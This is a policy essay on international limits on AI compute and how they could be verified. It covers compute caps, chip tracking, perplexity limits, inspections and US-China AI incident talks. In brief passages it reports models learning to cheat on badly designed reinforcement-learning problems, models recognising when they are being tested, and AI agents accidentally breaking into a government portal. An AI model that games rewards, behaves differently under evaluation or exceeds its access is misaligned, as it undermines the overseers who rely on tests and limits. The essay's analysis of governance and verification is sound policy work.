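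AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets minimums rather than maximums. A company would have to use perhaps 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. It would also have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions, so a company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would be helping its competitors advance. Twenty-five per cent would be a very large change. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6 per cent of its AI research compute for safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That figure is a share of research compute, not of all the company's compute.

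Both proposals apply to companies, mainly American ones, but two governments could agree to impose the same shares. The rule's advantage over a cap on training runs is that it slows the search for better algorithms as well as training, and companies keep most of their revenue. But as a company's total compute grows, so does the amount that a fixed share allows for research. Cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 3.3. If the company's compute doubled every year, the research would return to its old absolute level in about 21 months. The AI Futures Project adds that a constant share causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. The delay would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and the models could help with safety work.

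### Keeping chips from rivals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that lacked certified safeguards on frontier training. A new international agency would set the safeguards and help monitor them. Belfield would introduce the system in stages, beginning with a unique identity number for each chip and a registry of owners. The threat of an embargo has some force because advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't avoid the effects by stockpiling them.

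The Secure Chips Agreement would restrict members as well as outsiders, since members would have to regulate their own developers. But it would still work by denying chips to outsiders, and Belfield thinks the most likely version of the agency is one made up of American allies without China. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and give outsiders a reason to develop their own chips and more efficient algorithms, but replies that American export controls have already created those incentives. Belfield argues that existing controls cut China off entirely, whereas the agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

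Pax Silica is a coalition of supplier countries that the United States launched in December 2025. According to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it now has 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and critics call it non-binding and unfocused. In November 2026 the United States signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as VOA (2026) reported. The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. The declaration aims to secure production and does not limit the chips a signatory may buy or the models it may train. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed, exclusive groupings.

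The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, are important absences from that list. Neither signed, although the Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Even if both joined, chip denial would do little to limit the most capable models, because American companies build them. It could slow the country in second place, and it might preserve some control over supply that a later cap would need. But it is a different policy from restraint, and allies' willingness to deny chips is little evidence of whether rivals would agree to restraint.

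### How closely capability follows compute

The case for limiting compute rests on evidence that AI systems have become more capable as developers have used more compute. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and went from a system that could write passable paragraphs to one that could pass professional exams. Belfield assumes that this relationship will continue, and says the case for compute-based institutions would be much weaker if it didn't. The steep improvement in OpenAI's underlying models during 2026 fits this assumption fairly well, since OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

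Compute is also more practical to limit because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, while nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until it exists. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability directly, but use compute as the available substitute. They also think it is important to stop training before a dangerous model exists, since afterwards governments would have to control everyone who runs it.

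But as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a company that gives up much of its compute loses relatively little ground. ChinaTalk offers this as reassurance to Americans who worry about their lead, but it also implies that a mild cap would do little. If better algorithms triple what developers get from each operation every year, a common estimate, then halving the compute in a training run causes a one-time delay of seven or eight months. A tenfold cut causes a delay of about two years, and a hundredfold cut about four. These figures somewhat understate the effect of a cap because they leave out the further delay from having less compute for research. Even so, caps have to be severe to delay AI by much, which helps explain why the strictest proposal sets its ceiling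 below models that already exist.

### Better algorithms and falling thresholds

The same tripling weakens a fixed ceiling every year. Scher and colleagues take the figure from earlier research on training efficiency and apply it to their own thresholds. The table projects their numbers forward, assuming research continues at its past pace.

| Years after the treaty starts | What a $10^{24}$ FLOP run is worth in today's compute | Ceiling needed to hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that ceiling |
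|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 years |
| 1 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 8 months |
| 2 | $9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 81 days |
| 3 | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 27 days |
| 4 | $8.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 9 days |

After four years, an unmonitored cluster of the size the treaty allows anyone to own could train a model as good as today's $10^{24}$ FLOP models in nine days. Lowering the legal ceiling alone would no longer help, because the authorities would also have to find and watch much smaller groups of chips. Eventually they would have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

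Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, a reduction that would ordinarily take roughly two years. A regulator who revises thresholds once a year could miss such a jump.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, and many used far less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on social media in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Two years earlier, Belfield had described $10^{26}$ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and thought it possible that runs would reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ by 2030. An international reporting rule set at $10^{26}$ in 2024 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though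 a ban at $10^{24}$ would probably have covered them.

One response is to lower the thresholds over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise them regularly using capability tests, lowering the ceiling when a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less compute. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Either country could therefore keep the ceiling from falling, even as it became steadily less useful.

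The other response is to limit research, which is better in principle because it would slow the decline rather than react to it. Scher and colleagues think such limits are enforceable, partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That argument is weaker now that AI does some of the research. Infobae reported that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90 per cent of it. Interviewing a scientist may reveal little about what thousands of software agents have tried.

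Automated researchers still need chips, and under the treaty most of those chips would sit in monitored buildings. Automation therefore makes compute more useful to control, but it also makes a cap on training alone less adequate. Scher and colleagues leave companies free to run existing models because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through use alone. The models of late 2026 can do a substantial part of that research. An agreement signed now would need a rule about running models for AI research, like the one in Dean and Larsen's proposal, as well as one about training them.

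### Compute spent after pretraining

In *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which they have the model attempt problems many times and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. The results include "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from this later phase. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models.

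How much this weakens a compute cap depends on what the cap counts. A cap on pretraining alone would be nearly useless. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning and every other process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer couldn't avoid their cap by moving compute between training phases. A very efficient method of improving old models might still fit under their separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP, which they identify as a serious danger to their treaty.

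Compute spent on using a model is harder to limit. A reasoning model often gives better answers if it works for longer, and a company can run many copies at once on a hard problem. Training thresholds don't cover this use. Wenger's gigawatt limit would, because it applies to data centres whatever they are used for. Dean and Larsen's limit would also cover it when the problem is how to build a better model. Neither limit would stop a government from devoting its existing chips to other uses of a model it already had, such as planning cyberattacks.

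### Distillation and scattered training

A developer can also save compute by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk describes this as one of several ways Chinese companies follow closely behind American ones. They also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, use the same training materials and learn from published or leaked ideas. ChinaTalk puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow in these ways.

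This is a serious problem for chip denial, because following closely is worth about half a year to a country short of chips, and an embargo on hardware doesn't prevent it. But if a cap on the leaders' training stops American companies from producing stronger models, their followers have nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it mainly helps more people get hold of a dangerous model, rather than helping anyone build one more dangerous than any before.

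Developers might instead spread a large run across many small sites. By the arithmetic above, eight clusters of 16 H100s could together reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in three months, using about $4 million worth of chips. Reaching $10^{26}$ FLOP in the same time would take 800 clusters and $400 million, which a government or a large company could still afford. These figures assume no delays in communication between sites. In practice the delays would be long, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and ordinary connections are slow. The draft treaty would already forbid this scheme, since it counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster wherever they are, and it also restricts research on training across distant sites. The difficulty would be detecting violations.

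### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

If compute is only a substitute for capability, an agreement might do better to limit something closer to capability itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which appeared on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a text of $T$ tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The measure depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

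$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

$L$ is the log-perplexity, or loss, and perplexity is $e^{L}$. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test set of OpenAI's own code. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. A recent model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

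The proposal is for companies, not states. It doesn't yet specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would check, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted, citing Reuters. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the company would use perplexity together with other tests, and that whether developers could go beyond the first limit would depend on how well they can monitor their models.

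Limiting perplexity instead of compute would address the greatest weakness of compute limits, which is that they don't account for better algorithms. A better pretraining algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if the training run uses no more FLOP, so a perplexity limit doesn't need to fall every year to keep up. For this reason, a member of the evaluation group METR called perplexity much better than compute alone, in a personal comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

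A limit based on loss would not cover anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

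| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same perplexity, but their capability scores span 22 points. A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining has improved quickly again only since GPT-5.3.

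A limit could also change how companies train their models. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Kaplan worries about heavier reinforcement learning because badly designed practice problems can teach a model to raise its score by cheating. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour also found less of it in the company's larger models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are hard to interpret because the models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If larger models do misbehave less, that is a reason against any rule that favours small models with heavy reinforcement learning, as a badly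 designed compute cap could.

Companies could cheat on a perplexity limit, too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing, and would include it in a larger set of rules. Even honest companies' scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

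That last difficulty may decide the matter for a treaty between rival states. An inspector can't measure a secret model's perplexity without access to the model, or at least honest answers from it, but can look for chips and power lines even if a government doesn't admit to them. Compute is therefore the better basis for the treaty's main rule, provided the rule covers reinforcement learning and the use of models for AI research. Perplexity could help decide how far to lower the compute ceiling, which is the problem that compute handles worst. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would need some such evidence, along with tests of finished models, which Kaplan prefers to a single limit on loss. Those tests would catch gains like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which perplexity misses.

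## Whether states could check that limits on compute are kept

The main argument for starting with compute is that governments could check whether others were keeping the agreement. A government that expects others to cheat undetected is unlikely to sign, and if it does sign, it may be the only party that complies. In the formula for comparing agreements, verification raises the chance of a deal ($\Delta p$) and compliance with it ($c$). It also lowers the loss from a breach ($L$) if the breach is detected early.

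Chips are easier to count and control than algorithms or data, but rival states need to know whether the checks would catch a government determined to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. Failure at any of these could let a violation through. They assess only technical feasibility, though legal, commercial or sovereignty problems could stop a scheme before any engineering problem did. Their central finding is that the lower the ceiling on compute, the less likely governments are to find undeclared chips. Their organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, campaigns for an international AI treaty, and Koopmanschap also helped write the Compute Pause Button proposal. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for treaty campaigners.

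### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Once a state has declared a data centre, foreign inspectors can visit it, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately. Cameras can't show what the chips are computing, so the paper also describes *compute accounting*, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors test whether the log is true. The inspectors then work out whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a banned training run.

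Inspectors would need nearly complete records of chip use to enforce a low ceiling on the compute used in a single run, but rough accounting would be enough for a high one. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip sustains about $10^{15}$ operations per second, 4 per cent of those hours would be enough for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the ceiling were $10^{26}$ FLOP, the whole data centre couldn't reach it in a month even if it did nothing else.

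*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out one way to test the log. *Network taps*, devices that copy the data passing between chips, would capture evidence of what the chips did. The data centre would commit to its records in advance, so that it couldn't alter them later, and checkers would examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. One way to examine a job is to run it again and compare the results. If a fraction $f$ of the log is false and checkers rerun $n$ randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they pick at least one false piece is

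$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 4 per cent of the entries in the log are false, rerunning 100 entries chosen at random gives a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry, which nobody can yet guarantee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists testing for code and data designed to fool a rerun among the problems that still need research. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that do the rerunning, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

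Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast data can enter or leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, which takes little traffic, but couldn't exchange as much data as a joint training run normally needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses more doubt, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the limits might still hold back the largest runs for some years.

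A secure processor beside each AI chip could also record what the chip does and compare it with what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart believe that engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. If doubts remained after these checks, the operator could switch the chips off, and inspectors could verify that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort in judging verification technically solvable. It works only while the host government cooperates, a political condition they don't examine.

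### Tracking new chips

Few companies can make frontier AI chips. TSMC dominates manufacturing, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it also dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, while three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work whatever the limit on compute, because inspectors would track individual chips and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

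A server can also help check where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most about 150 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that this method, backed by physical inspections, is the most practical way to check locations. It would cost a significant but affordable amount, produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. The report also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. In 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate put a companion version into its annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating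 GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

American export controls have been an imperfect test of chip tracking, and CSET calls it indisputable that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China. Investigations are slow. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and American agencies were still investigating in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries. A US rule of 16 November 2026 therefore requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users.

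A treaty would make tracking easier, because the buyer's government would have agreed to help. But a government that signed and meant to cheat could use a state's resources to smuggle chips. China would also have to let inspectors track the output of its own chip factories. Tracking becomes less effective as production capacity spreads beyond today's few suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the opportunity to build controls that depend on having so few suppliers could close between 2032 and 2036.

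### Finding undeclared chips

Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and nearly 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

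A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. The facilities that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 per cent of the total, about three million chips. This figure probably overstates the problem under a treaty, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A treaty would begin with states declaring their own data centres, and intelligence agencies may know a good deal more than Epoch AI.

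Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. This method is reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, the demand of roughly 10,000 H100s, because a small building with that much cooling stands out. The evidence for this limit comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to set the limit precisely. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many hospitals, hotels and cold stores use power in a similar pattern.

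The table shows the largest training run that a cluster of each size could complete in about four months, if every chip sustains about $10^{15}$ operations per second.

| Size of cluster | Power | How visible it is from outside | Largest run in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Satellites usually find it | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
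| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Resembles many commercial buildings | $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | $10^{24}$ FLOP |

Satellites could therefore help to police a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP or above, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set theirs at $10^{27}$. They would be little use for the draft treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$, which a container of chips could reach in four months. This is a serious problem for the case for starting with compute limits, because a ceiling has to be low to delay AI by much, and governments can't check low ceilings from a distance.

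These limits apply to a government that isn't trying to hide anything. If a government is hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They add that if tracking new chips works, governments need to search thoroughly only when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards. The hidden chips would still become more useful each year as algorithms improved. Scher and Thiergart would focus mainly on tracking chips rather than looking for secret buildings, and the figures support that choice. But it makes a good inventory at the start more important, before owners have had years of warning.

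### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and think each could eventually detect violations without the others. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices separate from the chips, one relying on network taps and the other on sensors that measure things like power use. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. All six are designed to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, not 100 chips in a container.

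Several layers help a lot if they fail independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, three independent layers would expose it 87.5 per cent of the time, and six would expose it 98 per cent of the time. The three layers closest to ready all rely on people, and they probably don't fail independently. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and leave little for spies to pick up. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

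*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, based on one researcher's reading of published work. The table combines these ratings with estimates from Baker and colleagues, CSET, and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Monitored chips | Usable now, with the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | All three tasks | Usable now, effectiveness unclear |
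| Satellite images and power records | Undeclared chips | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip registry and location checks | New chips | Needs engineering work but no scientific advance |
| Network taps and reruns | Monitored chips | Needs research and testing against cheats |
| Meters and locks inside chips | Monitored chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

The verification methods that a treaty between rivals needs most are generally the least mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most demanding ones would take six to eight years or more in total. That would be into the early 2030s, well after leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated. AI systems might speed up the engineering, but new chips would still have to replace millions of old ones.

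Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic. They say states can't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, in which training spreads easily across small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover even that work. Their scheme would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and run the checks in a separate data centre, built for the purpose and inspected by both sides. The hardware could monitor chips only in data centres that inspectors know about.

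Some of the same people wrote these studies, so the studies agree more than independent ones would. Aaron Scher co-wrote the draft treaty, Scher and Thiergart's report, and Harack and colleagues' report. Miles Brundage co-wrote the last of these and Baker and colleagues' paper. The practical tests have been small so far. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which uses network taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing mechanisms against a government-funded team that tries to break them and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Results from such a team would be more useful than another assessment by the people who design the methods. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese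 researchers, also call for more research and testing before the two countries settle on practical arrangements.

An early start is still possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an earlier study by Mauricio Baker, concludes that preparation could make the difficulties for AI no worse than those nuclear treaties have managed. It recommends first building an incomplete system, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors can often make up for immature technology with more access, such as visits to data centres. If they are right, a government could accept a compute treaty well before the verification technology is mature, but only if it were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

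### What an inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why governments so often refuse. An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough that a cheat would expect to be caught, and it mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. If $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating in a given period, a deal with inspections is possible only when

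$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

The minimum amount of inspection needed to deter cheating rises if cheating would succeed quickly or bring a large advantage. The maximum amount a state would accept falls if inspectors would also learn other useful secrets. When the minimum is above the maximum, no amount of inspection works for both sides. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

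Coe and Vaynman's cases fit this account well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful naval limits covered large warships, which foreign spies could count without entering a shipyard. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement "closed" if each side can check it from outside, and "open" if checking it needs the other side's cooperation. Most of the Cold War agreements they studied were closed.

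Among compute agreements, a limit on building large data centres comes closest to a closed deal, because satellites can see the sites, but it is also one of the weaker restraints on AI. A ceiling on training runs would have to be an open deal. A frontier data centre holds the models themselves, unpublished training methods and customers' data, and may also run work for the armed forces, so an inspector inside would be close to many secrets. States would also be strongly tempted to cheat if a secret training run could produce a decisive advantage within months. So $\tau_{\min}$ is high and $\tau_{\max}$ is low. More access can make up for immature technology, as Scher and Thiergart say, but it also exposes more secrets.

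Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are even more pessimistic. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology is built into the economy and armed forces. States almost never managed to limit widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this "dead zone".

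That argument applies most strongly to military AI systems. A ceiling on training runs avoids much of the problem of telling military uses from civilian ones, because it covers both and inspectors need to know only how much compute went into a model. They would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. Inspections could also expose secrets, because the same data centres serve so many purposes.

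Engineers may be able to reduce that problem. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes techniques by which one side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result correct without revealing the data. An inspector would learn only that a training run had stayed below the ceiling. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises $\tau_{\max}$. The techniques require hardware that neither side could have tampered with, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the security features in current AI chips don't yet cover jobs spread over many chips, as every frontier training run is. A simpler measure is to keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors have less to see. Governments could start now, before there is a treaty.

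### Checking other kinds of pledge

Harack and colleagues also estimated how well states could verify several other kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
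| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pledge on military use would be much harder to check than a compute limit. The same model might summarise reports or select targets, and an inspector would have to examine the weapon or command system to tell which. Governments are least willing to give outsiders that kind of access. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict behaviour rather than capability in such cases. An attack is easier to observe than a program, but observing it reveals the violation only after the harm has happened.

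A pledge to test models before release falls between the two. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: confirming that the tested model is the one the company uses, protecting both the model and the test from theft, and designing a test that measures the right thing. Secure hardware could help with the first two. The third is a scientific problem, and it has become harder as models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Even with perfect access, inspectors could misjudge a model's abilities, whereas both sides would interpret a count of operations the same way.

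Supporters of limits on compute are probably right that these would be easier to verify than any other restriction on frontier AI. But states can already verify agreements to pool resources, and agreements to share warnings about accidents need little verification, because a government loses little if a partner fails to pass one on. Ease of verification is therefore a much stronger reason to choose compute limits over other restrictions than over agreements that restrict nothing.

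## Agreements that do not limit compute

Almost everything the United States and China agreed on in 2026 leaves both countries free to train whatever AI models they like. Most alternatives to compute limits do too. The main alternatives are incident notification, human control of nuclear and military decisions, red lines on particular uses and behaviours, shared safety research, cooperation against named catastrophic risks, and help for states without their own frontier AI.

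Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing meeting, China's foreign ministry announced an official AI dialogue, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held the first session around the time of the Washington summit. The Biden administration had also held AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

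### Incident notification

Under a notification agreement, each government would warn the other when an AI system had caused, or might soon cause, serious harm across a border. The main purpose is to prevent misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into the computers of a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the worst case, in which automated weapons or cyber systems on both sides respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents accidentally got into an Australian government portal in 2026 and that other AI companies had similar episodes.

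US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng the weekend before the Washington summit, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of the summit's results, in which the two sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same sentence from the White House, which calls the technology "super intelligence".

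Neither government explained at the time what would count as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. On 10 November Bessent repeated that the two sides had agreed to set it up (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). By early December neither government had announced that the channel was open.

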